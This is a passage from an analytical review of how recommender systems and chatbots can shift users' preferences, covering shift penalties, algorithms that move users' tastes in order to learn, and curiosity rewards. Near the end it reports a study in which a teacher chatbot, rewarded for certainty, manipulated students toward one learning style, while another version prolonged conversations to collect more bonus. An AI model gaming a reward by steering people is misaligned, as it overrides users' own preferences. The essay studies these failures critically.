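The unpenalised recommender that trained directly on the users fits the explanation better. The model estimated its engagement at 5.58, but the true figure was 7.49, so the model missed a quarter of what strong steering could achieve. For the penalised counterpart, the estimate was off by only 0.14. Four recommenders are too few to show whether distance from the data or the amount of steering causes the error, because the two probably increase together. But the model overrated both unpenalised recommenders and slightly underrated both penalised ones, whereas a safeguard should err in the opposite direction.

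### What if the choice model is wrong?

Carroll and colleagues also gave the network a wrong choice model, with the same formula but different values of β around the circle. The network still predicted preferences about as well as exact inference with the true dynamics, though larger errors in β reduced its accuracy more. A wrong choice model also predicted users' choices less well, so an operator could notice the error and correct it.

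Some errors, however, cannot be detected from users' choices. The formula depends only on the product of β and the user's preferences. Suppose Alice's liking for sports doubles from 0.5 to 1 while her β stays at 2. She then chooses exactly as she would if her liking had stayed at 0.5 and her β had risen to 4. A shift penalty should count a change in liking but not a change in consistency, and which one occurred cannot be determined from her choices. The simulation avoids the problem by giving all preferences the same strength and supplying the network with β.

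People may also choose differently because they have learned something. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment in which recommending an item had twice the effect of merely showing it, partly because recommendations changed what people believed about the item. A model that explains choices only by preferences would count this change in belief as a change in preferences.

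### One fitted model, or many

The network gives probabilities for what each user likes now, but it is a single fitted model of how preferences change. With no posterior over the dynamics, the average that defines the expected penalty has only one term. The recommender can gain by finding out what Alice likes, but not by finding out which preference dynamics are true, because it plans as if the fitted dynamics were certain.

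This depends partly on the simulated users, who all change by the same rule. If the records included both users with firm preferences and users with malleable ones, a single network could learn to tell them apart by their reactions. A recommender that plans several steps ahead could then gain by provoking a reaction that shows which kind a user is.

An ensemble would represent uncertainty about the dynamics themselves. The operator trains, say, ten networks on the same records from different random starting weights. Their predictions are mostly similar where the records are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere. Treating the networks as equally likely gives a rough posterior, and the average of their ten predicted shifts is the expected penalty. A Bayesian neural network represents this uncertainty more directly, with a probability distribution over its weights that is updated on the records.

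How the operator uses an ensemble in training determines whether the recommender has a reason to probe. If the simulator picks one of the ten networks at random for each simulated user and keeps it throughout, a recommender with a memory scores higher by finding out early which network it faces, just as it gained by telling firm users from malleable ones. If the simulator instead picks a new network at every step, the recommender can't learn about later reactions from an early one, so it gains nothing by probing. Engineers could easily choose between these methods for convenience, without noticing that the choice determines whether the recommender learns to experiment.

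Recommender engineers already use ensembles, but usually to penalise uncertainty itself. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ROLeR*, describe the usual form:

$$\text{score}=\bar r-\lambda_U P_U$$

Here $\bar r$ is the ensemble's average prediction of the reward, $P_U$ is a measure of uncertainty, such as the largest variance that any member predicts, and $\lambda_U$ is a weight. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) explains that such penalties keep a policy close to the data it learned from. When the records are fixed, the recommender can reduce the penalty only by avoiding uncertain slates. But if the operator keeps retraining on new data, showing an uncertain slate once lowers the penalty for showing it later. A planner that took the retraining into account could therefore gain by experimenting, even though the penalty is meant to make it cautious.

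An ensemble's disagreement is also an unreliable measure of what remains to be learned. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, in two idealised kinds of training, disagreement depends on the training procedure and not on the true uncertainty. In one of them, the ensemble's variance is the true variance multiplied by (α/τ)², where τ is the spread of the prior and α is a setting of the training procedure. The estimate is therefore four times too large when α is twice τ, and only a quarter of the true value when α is half τ. The ensemble's members are samples from the posterior only if their starting weights are drawn from the prior and training keeps them anchored to those starting weights.

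Measured uncertainty also depends on model size. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that disagreement between random forests, which are models built from many decision trees, shrinks towards zero as each forest gets more trees. A platform's measured uncertainty could therefore fall because it used bigger models, even if it had learned nothing new about its users. Its recommender would then have less reason to experiment on them, but it would also treat its predictions about untried feeds as reliable.

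Zhang and colleagues object to ensembles for a related reason. They argue that an inaccurate model of users also gives inaccurate estimates of uncertainty. On a benchmark from a real video app, they found that a leading ensemble method's reward predictions generally had high errors. They instead measure uncertainty by how far a user is from the most similar users in the records.

### What records cannot settle

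Better estimates of uncertainty do not make up for missing evidence. Suppose no feed in the records was more than 20% sports, and consider two rules for how a week's feed changes a user like Alice. Under the steady rule, her taste for sports rises by 0.5 times the share of sports in the feed. The accelerating rule is the same up to 20%, but each additional percentage point has three times the effect. An all-sports feed would raise her taste by 0.5 under the steady rule and by 1.3 under the accelerating one.

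Both rules give every record the same probability. By Bayes' rule, a system that starts by assigning the two rules equal probabilities still does so after a million users. Its expected shift for the all-sports feed stays at 0.9. Only a feed with more than 20% sports could distinguish the rules. A week at 40% sports would produce a rise of 0.2 under the steady rule and 0.4 under the accelerating one.

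Statisticians call this a lack of overlap between the old policy and the new one. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value of a new policy into two parts. The records can identify the part that comes from actions the old policy sometimes took, but not the part from actions it never took. A fitted model will still produce an estimate of the second part, but relying on that estimate means assuming that the model extrapolates correctly, an assumption Khan and colleagues call "strong and unverifiable".

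They propose giving bounds instead, assuming that outcomes do not change too abruptly. In the sports example, the recorded rise at 20% is 0.1. If the rise can change by at most 1.5 for each unit of sports share, an all-sports feed changes Alice's taste by somewhere between −1.1 and 1.3. With a limit of 0.5, the range is −0.3 to 0.5. The records are compatible with both limits, so choosing between them requires knowledge about people. A test is still useful when bounds are used. With the limit of 1.5, a trial at 40% that produced a rise of 0.2 would reduce the largest possible shift from 1.3 to 1.1.

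The simulated records of Carroll and colleagues had no such gap for single slates, because they came from something close to a large experiment. About 40% of the slates were those a random recommender would show, and the rest were drawn at random from a fixed set of 72. Carroll and colleagues hope that real records will be varied enough because they come from many different past policies. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), however, calls full coverage an unreasonable assumption for many real systems and shows that existing methods "can fail catastrophically" without it. One remedy it considers is to allow only actions that the old policy sometimes took. A recommender restricted in this way would gain nothing from learning about untried slates, but it could never show anything new.

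Records can also leave out a kind of user. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants already used the algorithmic feed when the study began, so their data could not show how the feed had affected them when they first started using it.

### The natural baseline calls for random content

Carroll and colleagues would ideally define natural shifts as those of a user who could see and weigh all the content there is. No such user exists, so they use a random recommender instead, because it isn't optimised for any goal. But a random feed can still change people's preferences. If 40% of a platform's videos are about sports, a random recommender will show Alice many of them, and if people come to like what they see often (the mere-exposure effect), she will come to like sports. The shifts that count as natural therefore depend on which videos the platform carries.

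To measure this baseline directly, a platform would have to show people random content for as long as the forecast runs. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a much milder experiment, in which the Chinese video app Kuaishou replaced some recommended videos with random ones for about two weeks, "without user awareness". The published data cover 27,285 users and 1,186,059 random videos, or about 43 per user. Over the month covered by the data, the same users received about 322 million ordinary recommendations, roughly 270 for every random one. The data therefore show how people react to an occasional random video, but not what they would come to like if their whole feed were random.

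Khan and colleagues point out that a full random feed, which shows every option at random, can also be ethically or financially prohibitive when some options are undesirable. An operator who avoids one for these reasons has to estimate the baseline from a model, and the 2022 model made its largest error in estimating the baseline.

### Work with real users' data since 2022

The 2022 results come from a small simulation whose designers deliberately made it possible for the recommender to gain by shifting users' preferences. Later researchers have used real data, though mostly for other purposes. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) presents recommenders that balance getting clicks against limiting harm as users' interests change. Its simulation starts from real movie data, but how interests respond to recommendations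 is still a modelling assumption.

The closest successor in method is a Netflix paper, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, in which Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to 35 days of viewing by about two million users. Like the 2022 network, the model turns a person's history into a current state of preference and uses a similar formula to predict what she chooses. The researchers then checked the model against an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did.

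This is much stronger evidence than a simulation can give, but it concerns choices, not lasting changes in taste. The model also gives each title the same recommendation boost for every user, so it cannot represent some people as more responsive to recommendations than others. The experiment changed prominence only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, and the model's estimate that fully random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% goes far beyond that range. Even the ordinary records were partly experimental, because Netflix's recommender already does some random exploration, which Zielnicki and colleagues use to separate the effect of a recommendation from the user's own taste.

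Other researchers have tried to measure influence without experimenting on anyone. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) had bots replay real users' viewing histories and then follow the recommendations by fixed rules. This shows what YouTube would offer a person with that history, but not how the person's preferences would change, because a bot has no preferences to shift. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, studied Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and found that, among users whose preferences changed, changing seemed to become harder over time. Ratings alone cannot show whether Amazon's recommendations were the cause.

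Records of real users also contain the effects of what the platform did to them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign caused, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The paper suggests that platforms could deliberately design such interventions as "strategic exploration tools to identify latent preferences".

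## Learning by moving users: an algorithm for changing tastes

If there is no data on how people respond to a certain feed, a system can find out only by changing what someone sees. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, present an algorithm whose first stage does this. It moves a user's tastes to a series of chosen points and measures them at each one before it starts to maximise reward. The results are theorems about a mathematical model of a user and involve no human subjects.

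### Menus, memory and unknown scores

In each of *T* rounds, the recommender shows the user a menu of *k* items out of *n*, and she picks one. Her *memory vector* *v* lists each item's share of her past choices. If 600 of Alice's 1,000 choices were sports clips, her entry for sports is 0.6. A preference model *M* turns the memory vector into a score between 0 and 1 for every item, and the scores determine how likely she is to pick item *i* from menu *K*:

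$$P(i\mid K,v)=\frac{M(v)_i}{\sum_{j\in K}M(v)_j}$$

If sports scores 0.8 and cookery and travel score 0.4 each, Alice picks sports half the time from a menu of the three. Her choice then becomes part of her memory, which can change every score. *M* can represent a "rabbit hole", in which items of one kind reinforce each other, or an interest that comes and goes in phases.

The recommender has the rule for how memory updates but not *M*, so it must learn *M* to learn how the user's preferences change. It cannot force her to choose any item, so the algorithm needs every item to score at least *k*²/*n* whatever her history, where *n* is the number of items and *k* is the menu size. With 100 items and menus of five, that minimum is 0.25. This is a strong assumption, because real people may have no interest at all in some of a platform's items. The recommender must also keep her choices varied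 overall.

### Move, query, move back

The learning stage begins by giving the user an even history, in which every item has the same share. The recommender then takes her to each of *S* chosen points in turn, measures her scores there and returns her to the even history. The length of each step depends on ε, the error allowed in the learned model. The table works this out for ε = 0.1 and *S* = 10, ignoring all constants and logarithms:

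| Step | What the recommender does | Order of length | Rounds each time | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad | Offers the items she has chosen least | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Move | Offers menus that tilt her history towards the chosen point | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Query | Offers menus that together cover every item, and counts her choices | 1/ε² | 100 | 1,000 |
| Move back | Offers menus that make her history even again | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |

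The whole stage takes 22,000 rounds. The recommender spends 20,000 of them moving the user and only 1,000 measuring her scores.

To compare items that never appear in the same menu, the recommender includes the same item in every query menu and counts how often the user picks each of the others relative to it. Her choices during a query also enter her memory, so measuring her preferences changes them. The algorithm limits this effect by building up a long history before it queries. After *t* choices, one more changes any item's share of that history by at most 1/(*t* + 1). At the first query point Alice has made 2,000 choices, so 100 more can change a share by less than 5 percentage points. At the tenth she has made 20,900, so 100 more can change it by less than half a point.

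The real numbers would be far larger. With 100 items and menus of five, a query needs 25 different menus, so 100 rounds would show each only four times. The formula for the length of a move also contains the factor 32*n*², which is 320,000 for 100 items. The analysis shows how learning time grows as the allowed error shrinks, but a platform could not follow it as a schedule.

### What the T^(3/4) bound promises

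Agarwal and Brown judge the algorithm by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best fixed mix of items in a reference set. This set contains the sufficiently varied mixes that the recommender could produce whatever the user's history. Over *T* rounds, regret grows in proportion to *T*^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore shrinks as *T*^(−1/4), so multiplying the number of rounds by 10,000 divides it by ten.

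The learning stage fits within this bound because the algorithm sets ε in proportion to *T*^(−1/4), which makes 1/ε³ proportional to *T*^(3/4). With ten query points and constants again ignored, learning takes up less than a tenth of all rounds only when *T* exceeds about two billion. The proof holds even if the learning rounds earn nothing, but it does not count their effect on the user as a loss.

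Agarwal and Brown prove that the task becomes impossible against a more ambitious benchmark. No algorithm can keep reducing its average loss relative to the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows *M* exactly. In their proof, earning the best late rewards requires committing early, before anyone knows which items will yield them, and by then the user's history is too long to change. They take this as an argument for varied recommendations, which avoid leading users into states that are hard to reverse.

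### Why small moves can be enough

The algorithm takes a long time to move users and doesn't move them far. With 100 items, menus of five and ten query points, the analysis covers only moves in which each item's share of the user's choices stays within about 0.002 of a percentage point of an even 1%. The recommender cannot dictate what users choose, so it can be sure of producing only mixes that are close to even.

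Such small moves can reveal the whole of *M* only if *M* is *locally learnable*, meaning that measurements in an arbitrarily small region are enough to predict the scores everywhere. A straight line has this property, because two points determine it no matter how close together they are. Agarwal and Brown prove the same for several more complex families of functions, including polynomials of limited degree.

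Closer points require more precise measurements, however. Suppose the score for sports is a straight-line function of its share in Alice's history, and the recommender measures the score at shares of 1% and 2%, with errors of up to 0.001. Its prediction for an all-sports history could then be wrong by almost 0.2. For a polynomial of degree *d*, the allowable error shrinks with the *d*-th power of the distance between the points, which is one reason the hidden constants can be so large.

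Functions made of separate pieces are not locally learnable. One example is the accelerating rule from the previous section, which changes at 20% sports. Gentle probing is therefore enough only if people's tastes follow a smooth formula of a known type.

### A long history is slow to move

Visiting points that are far apart can take exponentially many rounds. Suppose Alice has made 1,000 choices, 60% of them sports, and the recommender has to move her to a history that is 60% cookery and at most 30% sports. Her 600 sports choices stay in her memory, so she must make at least 2,000 choices in total before they fall to 30%. Moving her from cookery to travel in the same way takes the total to at least 4,000. After ten such moves the total exceeds a million, and after twenty it exceeds a billion.

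Agarwal and Brown prove a general lower bound on the number of rounds needed, which holds even for a recommender that can force every choice and freely read the exact scores. Suppose the learning method needs *m* points, and moving the user between any two of them, in either direction, must lower some item's share by at least γ. The number of rounds needed to visit them all then grows at least as fast as (1 + γ)^*m*.

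This protects a single user from a long series of large experiments but may not protect a population. The model has one user, and Agarwal and Brown leave groups of users with related preferences to future work. If many users shared the same *M*, a platform could move each of them once, to a different point, and combine the results. Moving ten users once each could then replace the ten successive moves of one user, and no one's history would need to double more than once.

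### What a shift penalty would count

Agarwal and Brown's recommender has no shift penalty, so we have to infer from the algorithm how such a penalty would treat the learning stage. In their model, the user's scores depend only on her memory vector, so an even history always gives the same scores. A penalty on her final preferences would therefore not count the moves between query points, just as it does not count the reversible probe in the firm-or-malleable example.

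A penalty summed over time would count these probes. Suppose each one moves the user's preferences a distance *d* and back at a steady pace. Her preferences are on average *d*/2 from where they started during the 2,000 rounds of movement, and *d* away during the 100 rounds of querying, so each probe adds 1,100*d* to the penalty. Ten probes add 11,000*d*, before multiplying by the penalty weight.

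Even this might not deter the system. If *d* is as small as the theorem allows, the sum is small too. A longer horizon also weakens the deterrent, as in the firm-or-malleable example. The time spent learning grows only as *T*^(3/4), while the benefit can grow in proportion to *T*.

Moving the user back restores the preferences she had after padding, but they are now about 22 times harder to change. She had made 1,000 choices after padding and has made 22,000 after the learning stage, so one more choice now changes a share by at most 1/22,001. A penalty on preferences alone would not account for this difference.

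The algorithm also returns the user to an even history. The model's user arrives with no history, so she has no earlier tastes to lose. A real user who arrived after years of watching cookery would lose much of that taste during padding, and the algorithm would never restore it. Even a penalty on final preferences would count that loss if the baseline were her starting preferences.

### Users who forget

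*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) models users whose older choices fade from memory. Each choice counts γ times as much as the one after it, where γ is a discount factor, so the effective memory is 1/(1 − γ) choices, or 1,000 at γ = 0.999. If the recommender could dictate Alice's choices, it would take about 700 rounds to cut sports from 60% of her memory to 30%, however long she had used the platform. Ten such moves would take about 7,000 rounds, compared with more than a million without fading. Forgetting therefore makes it easier to undo an experiment and to run another.

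One of the new algorithms has no separate phase of moving the user through chosen points. After an opening period in which it may show any menus, it starts maximising reward, and it pauses to measure the user's scores wherever she is each time her memory has drifted by a set amount. Because it never has to predict her scores at distant points, it does not need local learnability, only scores that change without sudden jumps. For users who never forget, it matches the *T*^(3/4) rate of the 2022 algorithm without taking them to points chosen for learning. It still shows users some menus purely to learn from their choices.

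A second algorithm in the 2024 paper aims higher, and again makes large, deliberate changes to the user's memory. It competes with almost any mix of items, including one in which the user picks the most profitable item nearly every time. It works for users who forget and whose liking for an item roughly tracks how often they have recently chosen it. The algorithm fills the user's memory with the same *k* items, pushes it to an even mix and holds it there to learn her scores. It then moves her whole memory step by step towards more profitable mixes, measuring her scores again as she changes.

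For users with very short memories, Agarwal and Brown drop the preference model. Their algorithm keeps one item in every menu for a long stretch and fills the other places with the items least present in the user's memory, so that her choices drift towards that item. It records the average reward, then repeats the process, favouring items that have produced high rewards. Each trial induces a different taste, and the system finds which taste produces the most reward without learning how tastes change. Removing a system's model of preference dynamics would therefore not necessarily stop it from experimenting on users.

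A system can also learn about a user to keep her preferences stable. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study users whose preferences shift towards content they enjoy and away from content they dislike. They show how to choose content that keeps a user's preferences approximately constant, and how to learn enough about a new user to do it. Since they assume a form for how preferences change, the system only has to learn her current preferences. This suggests that a system needs to know less to keep a user's preferences stable than to exploit whatever shift a penalty allows.

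### Random exploration moves people too

The random feed that Carroll and colleagues use as a natural baseline can itself change people's preferences. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) show that random recommendations can even make everyone's preferences converge on the same point. In their model, preferences and items are points in a space, and each recommendation pulls the user's preferences part of the way towards the recommended item. The recommender treats the user's preferences as fixed. A parameter *a* sets how strongly it favours the items it estimates the user likes, and at *a* = 0 it picks at random.

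At *a* = 0, every user ends up at the average position of all the items, wherever she started. One of the paper's simulations has items at (1, 0), (0, 1) and about (0.71, 0.71), whose average is about (0.57, 0.57). Users who start at (0.2, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.2) would both end up there under random recommendations.

Favouring the items that users seem to like has the opposite problem. When *a* is large, the recommender keeps showing each user much the same thing, and her preferences settle near it. Where they settle then depends on where they started. In the simulation, three users who started with different preferences ended with the same ones at *a* = 7 but with different ones at *a* = 8. A small change in how much a system explores can therefore determine whether users' preferences converge or diverge.

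Complete convergence depends on users having no lasting attachment to their original views. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, include such an attachment. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the user's initial opinion, her current opinion and the latest recommendation:

$$x_{k+1}=\alpha x_0+\beta x_k+(1-\alpha-\beta)u_k$$

If every recommendation is random, her opinion ends up fluctuating around a fixed average. Her initial opinion has a weight of α/(1 − β) in that average, and the mean recommendation has the rest. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, values that Lanzetti and colleagues use in one example, that weight is one third. A user who starts at 0.9 and sees recommendations that average 0 ends up around 0.3.

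A survey of the whole population can miss large shifts in individual users' opinions. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve, and the recommender draws one item for each user at random from the same curve and keeps showing her that item indefinitely. If users have no attachment to their initial opinions, each comes to hold the opinion she was shown. The overall distribution of opinions ends exactly as it began, but a typical user has moved by about 1.4 standard deviations. Lanzetti and colleagues likewise found, in simulations where users had little attachment to their initial opinions, that the population changed least when individuals changed most. An operator who calculated the shift penalty from population surveys could therefore record almost no shift even though nearly every user's opinion had changed.

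## Rewarding a chatbot for learning about its user

The recommenders described so far test users because what they learn helps them earn more reward later. A developer can also reward the learning itself. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, did this with a language model that plays a teacher. After each turn of a conversation, the teacher gets a bonus if a second model has become better at guessing what kind of student the teacher is talking to. The method is for new users, about whom a chatbot has no records.

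Most versions of the bonus made the teacher better at adapting to its students, but one version led it to push hands-on activities on students who had just said they preferred stories.

### Accuracy and certainty

Each student has a type *u*, here a learning style, which the teacher cannot see. Wan and colleagues assume that it stays fixed throughout the conversation. After turn *t*, a classifier reads the conversation and gives a probability *p*ₜ(*u*) to each type. Two possible bonuses are:

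$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{accuracy bonus:}&\quad p_{t+1}(u^*)-p_t(u^*)\\
\text{entropy bonus:}&\quad H(p_t)-H(p_{t+1}),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_u p(u)\log p(u)
\end{aligned}
$$

The student's true type is *u*\*. The entropy *H* measures the classifier's uncertainty. It is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one type and highest when it gives every type the same probability. The entropy bonus therefore rewards more confidence in any type, while the accuracy bonus rewards more confidence only in the true type.

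Suppose a student prefers stories and the classifier starts at 50% for each style. The teacher could ask her how she likes to learn, or it could propose one experiment after another until she goes along with them. With invented probabilities, the bonuses are:

| What happens | Probability of stories | Probability of hands-on | Accuracy bonus | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She says she likes stories | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.37 |
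| She goes along with experiments | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.40 | +0.37 |

The entropy bonus is the same in both rows, although the classifier is right in one and wrong in the other.

### Simulated students and fitness clients

Wan and colleagues used Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, to simulate students, and told it in each conversation to prefer either stories or hands-on activities. The larger Gemma 7B was the classifier and did not change during training. Another model scored each whole conversation without taking the student's learning style into account. The teacher's reward was this score plus nine times the bonuses. The baseline teacher trained on the score alone.

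Gemini 1.5 Pro, another Google model, then compared pairs of conversations and picked the one that adapted better to the student's style. In separate comparisons, it picked the better conversation overall. These are the percentages of comparisons that each teacher won against the baseline:

| Bonus | Personalisation, all students | Students who prefer stories | Students who prefer hands-on | Conversation quality |
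|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 75.25 | 94 | 56.5 | 40.25 |
| Change in log accuracy | 74 | 94.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| Level of accuracy | 63 | 66.5 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Information gain | 74 | 66.5 | 81.5 | 33 |
| Entropy | 48.25 | 0.5 | 96 | 64.75 |

The teacher with the change-in-accuracy bonus learned to ask about learning style in its first turn. Its advantage over the baseline was much larger with students who preferred stories, because the baseline already leaned towards hands-on activities. The results on quality are mixed, and the comparison favours the baseline because it trained on a score from a model of earlier judgements, which were made with the same instructions as the quality test.

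Basing the bonus on the level of accuracy, instead of the change, rewarded the teacher for prolonging conversations. If the classifier stays at 90% for the right style, the level bonus is 0.4 in every turn, so ten turns give twice the total bonus of five. The change bonus totals 0.4 however long the conversation lasts. The teacher with the level bonus prolonged its conversations and lost 81.25% of quality comparisons against the one with the log-accuracy bonus.

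Wan and colleagues also built a task with simulated fitness clients. Each client has 20 attributes, five of which determine the best of eight exercise plans. For example, an extroverted client who likes the outdoors and has no injuries should get a team sport. A scripted adviser that asked about these attributes succeeded 88% of the time, so the task is feasible. But the results for trained chatbots all come from the students, who have only two possible styles.

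### The teacher that settled the question itself

In a sample conversation under the entropy bonus, the teacher asks a student how she would like to learn. She says she loves stories and games, and suggests a story about a video game character. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too" and proposes experiments. The student agrees and adds, "I learn best when I can actually do things." They spend the rest of the lesson on activities such as modelling the circulatory system with playdough and a pump.

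Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". They think the teacher was trying to convince the classifier that the student belonged to one particular type, and they also blame the overall score for ignoring learning style. The entropy teacher won 96% of comparisons with students who preferred hands-on activities and 0.5% with those who preferred stories. The average, 48.25%, makes the bonus look useless rather than harmful. The entropy teacher's conversations also won most quality comparisons against the baseline and against every other version, so an operator who checked only quality would have chosen the controlling teacher.

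A better classifier would solve part of the problem. By Bayes' rule, a student's reply to a particular question is evidence of their type only if one type is more likely than the other to give that reply. If both types usually agree to an experiment when a keen teacher proposes one, their agreement is almost no help in telling them apart. A classifier that doesn't account for this will count polite agreement as evidence of a preference.

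But even a perfect classifier cannot prevent the problem if the student's preferences really change. Suppose half of all students prefer stories and half prefer experiments, and a push towards experiments converts four in five of those who prefer stories. After the push, 90% of students prefer experiments. A classifier that accounts for the push's effect can predict this without any input from the student, and the entropy bonus is 0.37. A question that identifies the student's style correctly 90% of the time gives exactly the same bonus. The teacher can therefore become more certain about students' preferences by making them more uniform, as well as by learning what they are.

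The accuracy bonus avoids this in the simulation because the developers chose each student's type and wrote it into her instructions. That label stays the same even if the student starts to talk like the other type, so the teacher loses its bonus if it pushes her toward that type.

A real user has no such label. If the developer asks her type after the conversation, her answer will reflect whatever the teacher did to her. In the example above, the probability that the classifier assigns to a student's current style then rises on average from 0.5 to 0.82, whether the teacher pushed or asked. A label collected before the conversation would remove this gain from pushing, but it requires the history that the method was supposed to do without, and it goes out of date when the user changes for her own reasons.

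A bonus without a true label does not always lead to control. The information-gain bonus rewards a change in the classifier's probabilities in any direction, and the teacher trained on it beat the baseline with both types of student. However, the bonus also rewards changes that cancel out. If the classifier moves from 50% to 90% for stories and then back to 50%, the two moves earn 0.37 and 0.51. This teacher also had the worst result on conversation quality.

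### Would an ideal planner need the bonus?

Wan and colleagues justify the bonus with a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to make a task easier to learn. They take it from Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*. Let *b*ₜ be the system's beliefs at time *t*, φ any score for those beliefs, such as how certain they are, and γ the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The shaped reward is:

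$$r_t=R_t+\gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1})-\phi(b_t)$$

Each turn subtracts what the turn before it added, so over *N* turns almost everything cancels:

$$\text{total with bonus}=\text{total without bonus}+\gamma^N\phi(b_N)-\phi(b_0)$$

The last term depends only on where the system started. If the interaction never ends and γ is below 1, the term before it shrinks to zero. The bonus then cannot change which policy is best, and an ideal planner would ask the same questions without it.

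The bonus can help a system that plans badly. Eck and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that gains 10 points for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and gains 10 for leaving the area. A robot that looked only a few steps ahead tended to leave at once. When it got extra reward for becoming certain about the rocks before leaving, it stayed to inspect them and earned much more.

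But conversations end, and shaping can then change which ending the system prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One earns a real reward of 100 and has a φ of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a φ of 1,000. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 110 and 1,000, so the system prefers the ending that earns no real reward. Setting φ to zero in the final state fixes this, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same condition.

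Wan and colleagues' bonuses do not include this correction. With their weight of nine, a conversation that raises the classifier's confidence in the right style from 50% to 100% earns an extra 4.5 points in total. With the correction, a bonus for changes in entropy would add the same total to every conversation, so controlling a student would earn no reward beyond what the task itself gives for it.

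A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged, as the theorem describes, also leaves any flaws in the original reward in place. The students' learning style did not enter the overall score, and Wan and colleagues note that optimising this score hurts personalisation. Such a bonus would therefore not be expected to produce a teacher that adapts. The 75.25% win rate probably means that their bonus changed the teacher's goal rather than only speeding up its training.

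By contrast, if the original reward included a shift penalty, a good planner would have a reason to learn about users even without a bonus, as in the firm-or-malleable example.

### Later rewards for asking

Researchers have continued to use both kinds of bonus. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) rewards a recommender for reducing the entropy of its beliefs about what to recommend, so the bonus is again for certainty. *InfoPO* (2026) measures how much a user's reply changes the model's predictions of its own next action, and reports that high scores mostly go to steps that matter for the task.

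Other methods rely on a known answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question by how much the reply raises a frozen model's support for the correct answer. The model is frozen because the reward could drift if the model being trained scored it. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards increases in belief in the correct concept but does not penalise decreases. If belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9, falls back to 0.5 and rises to 0.9 again, this rule gives a total reward of 0.8, instead of the 0.4 for a single rise. A separate efficiency term should discourage this.

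A system can also estimate how useful a question would be without being given a bonus for learning about the user. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a household robot considers several sets of preferences the user might have. For each set, a language model plays a user with those preferences and answers the robot's question. The robot then estimates how much better it could do the task with that answer. This is close to what an ideal planner would do, except that the robot assumes the answer reveals the user's preferences and never changes them.

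### Are questions harmless?

A chatbot that only asks questions may still influence people. Wood and colleagues found that asking questions had an overall effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was 0.29 when people were asked to predict what they would do, and 0.12, which could be due to chance, when they were asked what they intended to do. It was largest for consumer behaviour, at 0.34, and about zero for risky or undesirable behaviour. It was 0.38 in laboratories but 0.17 in the field, and it faded with time.

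Even these figures are probably too high. When Wood and colleagues corrected for unpublished studies, the overall effect fell to 0.15. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people and found an effect of only 0.06. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the effect was −0.02, and the margin of error included zero. A single neutral question about health therefore seems to change behaviour very little.

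These studies measured what people did, such as whether they attended a screening, not what they liked. Making people choose may affect their tastes more. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies of whether people come to prefer what they have chosen. It included only designs that correct for an old flaw, that a choice can reveal a preference the person already had. The effect size was 0.40, with no sign of publication bias, though the studies had only 2,191 participants in total.

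Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no effect of choice on later preferences in a large preregistered experiment with real money. They offered each person a lottery and randomly made the alternative plainly better or plainly worse, so that chance determined who chose the lottery. When people later compared it with a third lottery, those who had chosen it picked it about as often as those who had rejected it.

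Both results may be right. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested choices between lotteries with stated odds and prizes, without any trade-off, whereas tastes in teaching or music are vaguer. Kanwal and Tran, reviewing earlier research, report that choosing changes preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain. Unfortunately, a system that seeks information has most reason to ask about preferences it cannot predict, which will often be ones the user has not settled either.

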